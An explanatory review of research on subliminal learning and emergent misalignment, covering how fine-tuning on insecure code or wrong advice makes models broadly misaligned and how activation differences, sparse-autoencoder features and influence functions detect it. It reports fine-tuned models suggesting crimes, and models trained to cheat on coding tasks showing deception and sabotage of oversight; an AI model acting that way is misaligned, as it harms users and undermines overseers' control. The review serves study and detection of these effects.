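Comparing a model before and after training can reveal patterns that inspecting its training data does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few words. They translated this difference into related words, and also added an amplified version of it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a student model trained on number sequences generated by a model with a preference for cats, the related words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

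A language-model agent was given this activation data and asked what the training had been for. Without seeing the numbers or questioning the model, the agent worked out that the model had learned a preference for cats. Across 33 fine-tuned models of several kinds, an agent that could also ask five questions identified the broad aim 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation data.

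*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait directly from the LoRA addition, again without the training data. A method called SALVE instead uses the data, searching for prompts that fit the numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that some of those prompts name the animal. When the researchers mixed in numbers from unbiased sources, SALVE needed about the same proportion of biased numbers to begin naming the animal as students needed to begin favouring it. The preference can therefore be recovered from the numbers, but only with the help of a model.

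### Insecure code and unrelated questions

An expert could fully understand the training examples in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), unlike the meaningless-looking ones used in subliminal learning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one example, in which the user needs a program that fetches alerts only from approved web addresses. The supplied code checks only how an address begins, so it would accept one that starts with the company's name but leads to an attacker's server.

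An engineer who reviewed these records would expect the fine-tuned model to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but users said they wanted it for educational purposes. This prevented the effect, which therefore depended on the request as well as the code. The secure dataset is a looser comparison because it shares less than 5% of its requests with the insecure one, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

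In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and graded its responses to 44 test questions.

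Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

### Looking inside the misaligned model

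Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features and listed those that had become more active on the test questions. To find out which of these features affected misalignment, they strengthened them in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned models.

One feature had an especially large effect in both directions. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". They suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the imitation because imitating these characters makes the answers easier to predict, and this affects what the model writes on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing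 Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with interventions on a set of directions extracted before any harmful fine-tuning.

The feature also became noticeably more active before behaviour tests found any misalignment. When the researchers mixed wrong examples into correct data, its activity rose once 5% of the examples were wrong, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

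However, the team already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. When they listed features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the relevant ones were still among the top 100, but someone without that knowledge would have had to recognise them in the list. Minder and colleagues' agent, which had no hints, detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six misaligned models from the activation differences alone.

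Once a harmful behaviour is known, training data attribution can identify which examples contributed most to it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked examples with influence functions and then retrained models on selected ones. Models trained on high-ranking examples became more misaligned than those trained on low-ranking ones, but the paper found no convincing reason for the difference. The ranking was somewhat related to how wrong and how assertive an answer was, yet selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence, and the most influential examples differed between models. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found large differences among the bad examples, some of which produced more harmful models than others.

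### Evidence from more ordinary training

Underspecification is the best established of these effects outside artificial settings. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of it in every application they examined, without planting anything in the data. But how much it matters depends on the conditions of use. The image degradation was the most severe in their benchmark, and in the photographs of skin conditions, chance could explain most of the variation between copies for particular skin types.

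Published datasets are a misleading guide to how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists 49 fine-tuning datasets, of which 41 reportedly cause it, but researchers built or chose them to study the effect. Wang and colleagues also tested data containing mistakes that people had made naturally, such as insecure functions from public software and poor answers to mathematics questions. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the "toxic persona" feature was hardly active. They don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause the effect.

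Training with a realistic fault can still have side effects. When the same team trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight. Further training may also remove a problem before anyone sees it. Training on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritise checking the data they use near the end of training.

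Subliminal learning is most plausible where developers train one model on the output of a closely related one. Tang and colleagues found that it also occurs when the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Reading those texts would reveal only part of what the student learns from, because the teacher can give "bear" a higher probability without the word ever appearing. The researchers had planted the preference for bears in the teacher, so their results don't show how often teachers pass on traits that nobody intended.

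The detection methods have had the same artificial advantage. Minder and colleagues think the traces they found are so clear because every training example shared a theme. When they mixed the false facts used for training with an equal amount of general text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Broad training for conversation left little or no detectable trace.
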